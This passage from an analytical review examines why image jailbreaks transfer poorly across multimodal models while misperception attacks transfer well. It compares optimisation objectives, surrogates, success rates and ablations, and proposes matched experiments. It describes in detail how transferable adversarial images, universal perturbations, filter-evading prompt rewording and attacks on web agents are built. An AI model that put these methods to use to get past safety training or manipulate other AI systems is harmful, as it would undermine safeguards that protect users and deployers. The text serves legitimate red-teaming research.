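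### Experiments on three kinds of model

In the experiment closest to the mathematics, Gupta and colleagues used ten image classifiers with the same design and training pictures but different random starting points. They looked for a single perturbation that would make a classifier assign 20 pictures of one class to another class. Perturbations of the pixels worked nearly as well on new classifiers as on those used to make them. Perturbations added to the classifiers' internal numbers worked on the classifiers used to make them but hardly ever on others, except for some partial transfer at the first layer. Attacking up to seven classifiers at once did not improve transfer.

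Their pixel changes may have been large. The limits ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, so if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit was about four times the usual 16/255.

The language-model experiments used "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers that are placed in front of a request's embeddings and need not correspond to any words. Soft prompts optimised to jailbreak one of eight language models rarely worked on the others. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for classifiers because the method was unstable and its success varied widely between runs, even on the source model. The text attacks used for comparison came from an earlier study of different models.

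Soft prompts did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, made by training it further on three datasets. The versions' internal representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different companies. This fits the theory well, since a little extra training leaves Q close to no rotation.

Gupta and colleagues then attacked 16 multimodal models with text alone. They optimised each string of text on two models and tested it on the other 14. Success rates ranged from zero to 100 percent and appeared to be higher on models with the same language model as the source. Sharing a vision encoder made little difference, as expected, because the models received no images.

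Gupta and colleagues also compared how multimodal models represent 100 small photographs. No two models had similar representations just after the projector, but models built on the same language model had nearly identical ones by the final layer. When they optimised a jailbreak directly on the projector's output instead of on the image's pixels, it did transfer. They conclude that the projector stops image jailbreaks from transferring.

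Schaeffer and colleagues had come close to the same conclusion. When their jailbreaks failed on the closely related model whose projector was trained in a separate stage, they inferred that how the encoder's output enters the language model is critical.

Oddly, though, the jailbreaks on the projector's output transferred at the stage where the models' representations of photographs looked least alike. This may be because, according to the formula, a push's effect depends on how a network processes its internal numbers, not on where it places ordinary photographs. Language models with a common origin probably process these numbers in similar ways, even when their projectors place the same photograph differently.

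### Why pictures are a problem for the theory

Pixels are as much a shared input as words are. In the theory's derivation, an altered picture is just another input x, so two networks that compute the same function must respond to it identically. Gupta and colleagues instead rely on an analogy to treat a picture as something like an internal perturbation. They regard text as a multimodal model's real input, and compare pictures to a brain implant that disturbs the model's activity from inside.

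A later version of the work, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, gives a more concrete reason. Text enters through a shared, discrete tokenizer (the step that splits text into units), while images pass through a projector specific to each model. But a model-specific first step cannot be the whole difference between images and text, because each language model also has its own embeddings for those text units, which is partly why soft prompts don't transfer.

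Misperception attacks are a bigger problem for the idea that pictures always behave like internal perturbations. They also alter pixels, and their effects pass through the victim's own projector. Yet in tests by Nie and colleagues, O-Attack succeeded on at least 49 percent of pairs with each of 24 models, which should be close to impossible if the idea were right.

Gupta and colleagues concede in an appendix that some adversarial images transfer. They list three ways these images differ from the jailbreaks they set out to explain: some contain meaningful content, some provoke toxic text without making the model follow harmful instructions, and some are made for one specific target instead of working with any request. Their examples of the last kind include AttackVLM, the early misperception attack. They write that it is unclear which difference matters most.

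### An explanation based on what models learn to read

The most likely explanation is an inference from these results, since none of the studies contains the full argument. It starts with what the attacker aims at.

Suppose the victim's encoder, e_B, represents every picture as a rotated version of what the surrogate's encoder, e_A, produces, so that e_B(x) = Q⁻¹e_A(x). In a successful misperception attack, the surrogate represents the altered panda almost as it represents the dog picture t. For the victim, it follows that

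e_B(x + δ) = Q⁻¹e_A(x + δ) ≈ Q⁻¹e_A(t) = e_B(t)

The rotation no longer matters because the victim represents the altered panda with almost the same numbers it uses for the dog, and its projector and language model have learned to describe dogs from those numbers.

An attacker optimizes a jailbreak image to produce any encoder output that makes the surrogate's language model comply, even one unlike the output for any real picture. Developers all train their models to describe a photograph of a dog as a dog, and to refuse many of the same requests. But they share no training target for how a strange encoder output should affect a refusal, so the same image may make one model comply and have no effect on another.

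The derivation assumes that the same rotation relates the two encoders even for altered pictures. Training on ordinary pictures doesn't guarantee this, and a perturbation that exploits a quirk of the surrogate will break the relation. That would explain why misperception attacks failed so often before attackers used random crops and several encoders.

The best evidence for this account is that image jailbreaks failed to transfer even between models with the same vision encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues say that training such models adjusts the projector and the language model. If the encoder stayed fixed, it produced identical output for the jailbreak image in both models, so the failure must have arisen after the encoder. An image that this encoder represented as a dog should have made both models identify a dog, because both had learned to recognize dogs from its output.

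The main difficulty is that text jailbreaks often transfer, so models must share some weaknesses in their refusals. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that, in tests of 33 jailbreaks on 20 open models, transfer was greater between models that represented harmless prompts similarly. Training one model to imitate another on harmless data also increased transfer. Jailbreaks that had the model play a persona transferred far more often than those written in cipher.

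Refusals in different models therefore have something in common. A persona prompt can reach a shared weakness because it is written in ordinary language that all the models understand. An image jailbreak could presumably do the same if many models read its content alike. UltraBreak may be an example. Cui and colleagues found that text-like patterns appeared in its images once the images had to work when moved, rotated or resized. They suggest that models recognise these patterns because so many have learned to read text.

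One could test the account by checking whether jailbreak images produce encoder outputs unlike those of any ordinary picture, and whether the images that transfer produce less unusual outputs.

### How similar the encoders are

The account requires encoders to agree on which pictures are alike, but not to use the same numbers. Nie and colleagues measured this kind of agreement with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold two encoders' outputs for the same pictures, one row per picture, with the average row subtracted. Then

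CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If Y is a rotated copy of X, all three norms are equal and CKA is 1. The two networks in the worked example would therefore have a CKA of 1, even though (3, 2) and (2, −3) have a cosine similarity of zero.

This difference helps to reconcile the findings. Gupta and colleagues reported that some independently developed language models had CKA scores as high as 0.99, although their cosine similarities were below 0.05 and soft prompts did not transfer between them. The formula in their appendix doesn't subtract the mean, which can inflate the scores. Some groups of multimodal models also had high CKA despite low cosine similarity after the projector. Their representations of images may be more alike than Gupta and colleagues suggest, and may differ partly in their coordinates.

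Nie and colleagues used 1,000 captioned photographs to compare the last five layers of two CLIP encoders with those of the encoders in LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL3.5, and found them substantially similar. This supports the idea that a picture made to resemble the target on CLIP will also resemble it on other encoders.

This support is limited, however, because LLaVA is built on CLIP features, so InternVL3.5 is the only test of similarity to a different family. The photographs were also unaltered, and two encoders can agree on ordinary photographs while disagreeing on adversarial ones. Nie and colleagues note that CKA alone does not establish that an attack will transfer.

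A larger comparison would be more informative. O-Attack succeeded on 96 percent of pairs with LLaVA-1.6, 90 percent with InternVL3.5 and 71 percent with Gemma 3. If attacks transfer because encoders are similar, Gemma 3's encoder should be the least like CLIP of the three. Anyone can check this because Gemma 3's weights are public.

### Whether capable models converge

Gupta and colleagues also discuss the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, that models' internal representations become more alike as models grow. One possible reason is that models learn from much the same data, roughly the whole internet. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this convergence could eventually let even representation-space attacks work on many models.

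If models become more alike in which images they represent as similar but still use different coordinates, misperception attacks should get easier, while attacks on internal numbers should stay as hard as they are now. Only convergence on the coordinates would make both kinds of attack easier.

Results on closed models give mixed support to the convergence hypothesis. If convergence were the main influence, an unchanged attack should work better on each new generation. M-Attack became more successful on newer Claude models but much less successful on newer GPT models. This does not refute the hypothesis, because changes in how companies train encoders or process images could easily hide a slow general trend.

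*Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* gives a reason to doubt the strongest form of convergence, in which images and text end up with the same representation. It reports that no linear transformation could align models' image and language representations, and argues that scale is unlikely to fix this because images and text contain different information. But misperception attacks seem to need agreement only between vision encoders, not between images and text. Perturbations computed on DINOv2 encoders, which never learned from captions, worked well on GPT-4o.

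### Fragile features that models share

Encoders may also share weaknesses, not a sound understanding of pictures. An encoder can learn to rely on faint patterns that help identify objects in ordinary photographs but that small pixel changes can create or erase. For example, some fine texture might be more common in photographs of dogs than of pandas. If many encoders rely on that texture, adding it to a panda photograph would mislead them all, even if no person could see a dog. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Waseda and colleagues that traces failures of transfer to fragile features that the source and target models do not share.

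Some of the ablations fit this idea. Perturbations computed with small patches misled GPT-4o but rarely Claude 3.7, which would be expected if the two models relied on different fine patterns. However, some perturbations contain visible outlines of the target objects. This fits the idea less well, because it suggests that people could also recognise at least part of what transfers.

The two ideas are compatible. An encoder output close to that of a real dog picture would be readable to every model, whether the attacker produced it with a dog's outline or an invisible texture. But shared fragile features can't explain the gap alone, because an attacker optimising a jailbreak can use them too. Jailbreaks failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder, which share all of its fragile features.

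### Overfitting to the surrogate

Lin and colleagues instead propose that jailbreak images overfit. They made images that led LLaVA-1.5 to begin its answer with "Sure, here is", then measured how much they could change the pixels or the model's weights before the attack failed. The loss, which is low when the model is likely to produce the phrase, started near zero. Changing pixel values by 0.03 in the worst direction raised it above 0.28, which they report was enough to make the attack fail. Changing the model's weights by 0.0002 was also enough, and another model's weights differ by far more than that.

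(By their formula, a loss of 0.28 still gives the phrase a probability of about 76 percent, so it is unclear why the attack should fail there. They may have averaged the loss over the tokens.)

They then looked for the source of this fragility by mixing the model's activations for the jailbreak image with those for an ordinary picture. At layer 31, the attack still worked when the jailbreak image made up only 60 percent of the mixture, but at layer 11 it needed more than 90 percent. The longer the optimisation ran, the more the attack depended on fine patterns in the image. After 750 steps, removing a single band of fine detail stopped it.

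Lin and colleagues designed FORCE to correct both problems. It favours images that keep working when slightly disturbed, and weakens fine patterns that have too much influence. On Idefics3, an open model, it raised the success rate from 53 to 64 percent, with up to 100 images per request. On the three closed models, it gained between zero and 3 percentage points over the ordinary method on each set of requests. Lin and colleagues call this an average improvement of 70 percent, which is possible only because the starting rates were so low.

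If fragility were the main obstacle, reducing it should have helped more, though FORCE may not have reduced it enough. Fragility could also be a symptom of encoder outputs unlike those of any real picture. Such outputs may affect the language model unpredictably, so that small changes undo the effect.

UltraBreak's ablations show more clearly that overfitting matters. The table gives AdvBench success rates for the surrogate (Qwen2-VL) and the average across Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V. It leaves out LLaVA-1.6, which nearly always complied with the special wording alone.

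| Version of UltraBreak | Surrogate | Three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Wording without an image | 10% | 4% |
| Image without constraints | 63% | 13% |
| Image without the loss based on meaning | 58% | 24% |
| Complete | 73% | 46% |

The constraints include random movement, rotation and resizing, along with a penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Without them, the image still worked on the surrogate but lost most of its effect on other models. On SafeBench, the unconstrained image even did better than the complete method on the surrogate (90 against 82 percent), but it did worse on the other models. M-Attack's ablation had the same pattern, in that the closest fit to the surrogates gave the worst transfer.

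Cui and colleagues attribute poor transfer to a "spiky" loss, meaning one that rises and falls sharply as the image changes. Their own results complicate this explanation, because they report that the constraints made the loss spikier, yet the constrained image transferred better than the unconstrained one even without the smoother loss based on meaning. A spiky loss makes a good image hard to find, which is a different problem from finding an image that works only on the surrogate.

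Overfitting therefore affects both misperception attacks and jailbreaks, and similar remedies help with both. It explains why some attacks of each kind transfer better than others, but not why jailbreaks remain harder to transfer after these remedies.

### Too much freedom

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image jailbreaks transfer poorly because an attacker has too many possible images to choose from. A text attack with 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible strings. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, each with 256 possible levels, which gives roughly 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible images. Among so many, the optimisation can find an image that exploits a separate weakness in each surrogate rather than one they share. This would explain why jailbreaking eight models at once took no more steps than jailbreaking one, and why it didn't improve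 transfer.

The number of possible images can't explain the gap, however, because misperception attacks also have a huge number to choose from. At a budget of 16/255, each color value in a pixel can take up to 33 levels. A 224 by 224 pixel image therefore allows about 10 to the power of 229,000 perturbations, far more than the number of text strings.

How tightly the goal restricts the image probably matters more than how many images are possible. Matching a target's embedding fixes a long list of numbers for each surrogate, all tied to the content of a real picture. Making "Sure" a likely first word is a much looser goal, which a great many encoder outputs might achieve. Each surrogate added to a misperception attack therefore pushes the image towards the same content, while the optimisation can satisfy one added to a jailbreak in some unrelated way.

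Schaeffer and colleagues predicted that reliable transfer might require better constraints, since more surrogates were unlikely to constrain the image enough. UltraBreak partly supports this, because it achieved transfer with one surrogate and a restricted image. Its looser goal also improved transfer. Transfer seems to benefit from restricting the image to patterns that many models can recognize, while leaving the model free to comply in its own words.

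## Whether the two sets of experiments can be compared

Misperception attacks and image jailbreaks have largely been studied separately, and the experiments differ in much more than the attacker's goal. Some of these differences make the gap in transfer look larger than it is, and others make it look smaller. The table compares Li and colleagues' study, which introduced M-Attack, with Schaeffer and colleagues' large jailbreak study.

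| | M-Attack | Image jailbreaks | Likely effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task for one altered image | Make a model report one target when asked for a description | Make a model comply with many requests (416 to 48,000 used to make the image) | Widens it |
| Limit on pixel changes | 16/255 in the main tests | None | Narrows it, if anything |
| Optimisation steps | 300 | 50,000 | Unclear |
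| Surrogates | Three CLIP image encoders | One to eight complete multimodal models | Probably widens it |
| Quantity optimised | Similarity of two embeddings | Probability of harmful responses | Probably widens it |
| Bar for success | Two descriptions rated above 0.3 for similarity | Answer rated for being both harmful and helpful | Widens it |
| Victims | Closed models with safety training | Open models with no safety training of their own, though some of their language models had it | Narrows it |

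Jailbreak researchers often don't limit how much an attack can change the pixels. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), an early study of images that provoke toxic text, started from random pixels and allowed arbitrarily large changes. This freedom may encourage overfitting. But it would make misperception attacks trivial, since the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of the dog. A fair comparison would have to apply the same small limit to both attacks.

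The choice of surrogates probably puts jailbreaks at a disadvantage, because a complete open model usually has to stand in for a much larger closed one. When Cui and colleagues made their UltraBreak images on versions of one model with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, the images made on the larger version generally transferred better. Studies limited to small surrogates may therefore underestimate what an attacker with more resources could do.

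The models attacked in the 2024 jailbreak study should have been easy to jailbreak. Many shared an image encoder with the surrogate, and Schaeffer and colleagues reported that the models typically gave harmful answers around 25 percent of the time without an attack. Safety training and filters make closed models harder to jailbreak, but they rarely matter when the target is a harmless picture of a dog. Cui and colleagues changed the wording of their prompts for closed models to avoid keyword-based detection.

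The number of images behind each success rate also differs. M-Attack's rates come from 100 or 1,000 separately computed images, whereas Cui and colleagues tested a single image per configuration on all the requests. Testing on 520 AdvBench requests measures fairly precisely how well that image works, but not how much the result would vary between images made the same way.

### One perturbation for many pictures

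Universality is the easiest of these differences to test, because researchers can make misperception attacks universal too. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, did this in January 2026 with TarVRoM-Attack. For each target picture t, they looked for one perturbation δ that maximises

average over source pictures x and surrogates f of cos( f(x + δ), f(t) )

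They used 100 targets. They computed each perturbation on 20 source pictures and tested it on 30 others. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and the success threshold was 0.3.

Ordinary perturbations fail this test because they depend on the picture they were made for. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, FOA-Attack makes a model see a cat partly by exploiting shadows in the source picture. When the same perturbation is applied to another picture without those shadows, the model no longer sees a cat.

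TarVRoM-Attack compares each altered picture with several views of the target, including one centred on the area where the surrogate's attention is highest. It gives more weight to the parts of the altered picture that already resemble something in the target. It also starts from a perturbation trained on many targets instead of from zero. On GPT-4o, the extra views raised the success rate on new pictures from 38 to 51 percent, the weighting added one percentage point, and the trained starting perturbation added about ten.

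| Success rate | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack, on the pictures it was made for | 93.0% | 85.4% | 18.0% |
| FOA-Attack, on new pictures | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Universal version of FOA-Attack, on new pictures | 38.0% | 36.8% | 8.7% |
| TarVRoM-Attack, on new pictures | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |

On GPT-4o, TarVRoM-Attack beat the best baseline, the universal version of FOA-Attack, by 23.7 points. The gain on Gemini was 19.9 points. On Claude the best baseline was a different method, at 10.9 percent, and the gain was only 5 points.

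For this question, the drop in success from making an attack universal matters more than the gain over other universal methods. TarVRoM-Attack's rates on new pictures are about a third lower than FOA-Attack's on its own pictures for GPT-4o and Gemini, and slightly lower for Claude. A similar proportional drop for jailbreaks could lower a 90 percent success rate to 60 percent, but it could not produce the near-zero transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues found.

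The disadvantage might also shrink with more source pictures. On GPT-4o, TarVRoM-Attack succeeded on 9, 27, 42 and 62 percent of new pictures when it used 2, 5, 10 and 20 source pictures, respectively. The rate was still rising at 20, the largest number in that comparison.

### Many pictures and many requests

This control is only partial, because the two kinds of attack are universal in different ways. TarVRoM-Attack has to work on many pictures, but the request is always for a description and the intended answer is always the same cat. A universal jailbreak is a single picture that has to work with many requests, each of which needs a different answer. It has to change how the model responds to harmful requests in general, and success with the cat is weak evidence of how hard that is.

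Several jailbreak results suggest that making one image work for many requests is not the main obstacle either. Schaeffer and colleagues' images worked on new requests to the models they were made to attack, and failed only on other models.

Gupta and colleagues provide a useful comparison with their tests of text attacks. They used the model family that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used, made each attack string with 25 harmful requests, tested it on other requests, and rewarded answers that were both harmful and helpful. Some strings still transferred very well. So, at least for text, an attack can transfer even when it has to work across many requests and meet a demanding standard for success.

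Cui and colleagues compared three attacks that all use universal images. They made the attacks with the same surrogate and the same small set of harmful requests, then tested them on five other open models. Without an attack, the models complied with 6 percent of AdvBench requests on average. They complied with 5 to 6 percent under two older attacks, VAJM and UMK, and with 52 percent under UltraBreak. UltraBreak's special wording accounts for part of that lead, but its image clearly helped on most of the models.

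Making a separate image for each request doesn't guarantee transfer either. FORCE does this and still hardly ever worked on GPT-5. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang and colleagues reached a success rate of 70 percent on InternVL3.5 with a separate image for each request and 55 percent (22 of 40) with one image for all. The two versions were not tested on the same requests, so the 15-point difference is only a rough guide to how much using a single image lowers the success rate.

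A better control would test misperception attacks with many requests. Researchers could ask a hundred different questions about the altered panda and count how many answers fit the target picture of the dog. If the victim model encodes the panda as a dog, most answers should fit the dog. Nie and colleagues ran similar question-answering tests, but they counted answers that were wrong about the original picture, not answers that were right about the target.

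### How much of the gap survives a strict bar

A description can pass the 0.3 threshold by sharing a general theme with the target, whereas a jailbreak has to produce an answer that would help someone do harm, which seems a much higher standard. The keyword scores show how far misperception rates fall under a stricter standard.

| Requirement on GPT-4o's description | M-Attack, own pictures | TarVRoM-Attack, new pictures | FOA-Attack, new pictures |
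|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.3 | 95% | 61.7% | 3.3% |
| At least one keyword | 82% | 52.0% | 4.5% |
| About half the keywords or more | 54% | 34.5% | 1.9% |
| All the keywords | 13% | 9.9% | 0.1% |

The results in the last column are close to chance because FOA-Attack's perturbations hardly work on new pictures. Almost nothing matches all the keywords by chance, so even TarVRoM-Attack's 9.9 percent reflects a real effect.

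The best evidence on a universal image jailbreak against closed models is UltraBreak's gain of 10 to 14 points over plain requests. Against M-Attack's 54 percent, that leaves a gap of about 40 points. Against its 13 percent, there is no gap at all. (GPT-4o was not among UltraBreak's victims, so this is a loose comparison.)

The strictest threshold could even reverse the order, since M-Attack's 13 percent on GPT-4o is far below the 42 percent that Jailbreak Connectivity reached on the much newer GPT-5.6. That does not show that jailbreaks now transfer better, because this threshold would also reject many good descriptions of the real target.

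The ceiling should therefore be the share of real-target descriptions that pass. If GPT-4o mentioned every keyword for 40 percent of the real targets, M-Attack's 13 percent would be about a third of the best possible result. For jailbreaks, the ceiling could be the success rate on the surrogate itself. Until someone measures the ceiling for descriptions, matching about half the keywords seems the fairest standard, and most of the gap from 2025 remains under that standard.

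Researchers can also use a looser standard for what counts as a jailbreak, as Niu and colleagues did in the study that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised for lacking a baseline. They counted answers that partly described a harmful picture or merely rephrased the request. Some of their images also began as pictures of something harmful, such as a grenade, which made such answers more likely. Even so, their rate on LLaVA was about 25 percent, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues saw on their own models without any attack. The looser standard produced apparent transfer even though the images may have had no effect.

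Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the probability that a model gives the harmful response, which requires no threshold for success. This probability should have risen if their images had moved other models part of the way towards compliance. They found no transfer to models outside the attacked set by this measure either, even after much longer optimisation. The strict threshold therefore cannot explain their result, though it may still exaggerate the gap on closed models, where outsiders usually cannot measure this probability.

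### The missing experiment

A direct test would use the same surrogates, victims, source pictures, perturbation budget, number of steps and number of requests for both attacks, and change only the goal. No study discussed here has done this. Comparing results across papers is much less reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues complain that some jailbreak papers misdescribe their methods, which readers can discover only by examining the code.

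The quantity optimised needs separate treatment, because it usually changes along with the goal. A misperception attacker could also raise the probability of the answer "This is a dog" on complete models, as jailbreak attackers do with harmful answers. A jailbreak attacker could also match embeddings. That gives four combinations:

| Goal | Match an embedding | Raise the probability of an answer |
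|---|---|---|
| Misreport the picture | Transfers well to closed models | Rarely tested |
| Comply with harmful requests | TA-SPA, which added 15 points on one open model | Almost no transfer in 2024, partial transfer since |

The most informative experiment is the missing one, which would optimise images to make the answer "This is a dog" likely. If these images transferred well but images optimised in the same way for harmful answers did not, the harmful goal itself would be the obstacle. That would be expected if models learn to interpret images in similar ways but share few weaknesses in their refusals. If the dog images also failed to transfer, the main problem would be the method of optimising an answer's probability. Today's low jailbreak rates would then be poor evidence of safety, because a better objective might raise them sharply.

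A third possibility is that jailbreaks work about as well as misperception attacks when everything else is equal, and the gap comes mostly from how researchers have designed their experiments. UltraBreak makes this somewhat more plausible than it was in 2024, because changing only the objective and the image constraints greatly improved its transfer.

Testing a harmless change in behaviour, such as answering every question in verse, would also help, because models are not trained to refuse it. If an image that prompts verse transferred and a jailbreak image did not, the likely reason would be the victim models' safety training. If neither transferred, the problem would be with changing behaviour through an image, harmful or not.

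The experiment need not be enormous. To detect a difference of 15 points between two success rates near 50 percent, with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of finding it, each attack needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.15² ≈ 174

independent trials. For universal images, however, a trial has to be a new image. Testing one image on 174 requests would not be enough.

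### Studies that come close

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, held more of the setting fixed than most studies. They attacked web agents on 200 tasks, in which the attacker tried either to make the agent get a property of an item wrong, such as its colour or price, or to make it take a different action, such as adding the item to the shopping cart. They altered a single picture on the page within a budget of 16/256, using four CLIP models as surrogates.

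In one version, GPT-4o captioned the pictures and then used the captions to help choose actions. The attack made 38 percent of the captions misleading enough that an agent following them would have done what the attacker wanted, but the agent did so in 19 percent of tasks. So even with the same pictures, surrogates and victim, about half of the successful misperceptions did not lead to the action the attacker wanted. When the agent worked from the screenshot without captions, it took that action in 10 percent of tasks.

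(The 67 percent success rate that a later survey quoted from this work appears to come from an attack on GPT-4V in which the captions came from an open model whose weights the attacker had. It is not evidence of transfer to a closed model.)

The drop in success rate from changing a model's caption to changing an agent's actions is much smaller than the drop from misperception to jailbreaks in the 2025 experiments. But none of the attacks on the agent aimed to make it produce harmful instructions, and their overall success rates combine cases where the agent formed a false belief with cases where it changed its actions.

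Wu and colleagues also found that, in a simulated test with a fairly large picture, success fell from 55 to 38 percent when the page contained text describing the original picture. A matched experiment should therefore control the prompt as well as the picture. "Describe this image" does not work against the perturbation, whereas a typed request for something dangerous may lead the model to refuse before the picture has any influence.

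There is also a little evidence about forcing a particular output that models are not trained to refuse. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Bailey and colleagues optimised images on two open models at once for goals other than jailbreaking and could not show transfer. They also list a study by Luo and colleagues, which sought a chosen output across many prompts, as not transferring between models. In the later test of browser agents, images optimised for an exact command worked on other models only about a fifth of the time. All of these results come from open models, and the attacks lacked many of the refinements that made misperception attacks succeed. Still, they suggest that forcing a particular output transfers poorly even when models are not trained to refuse it.
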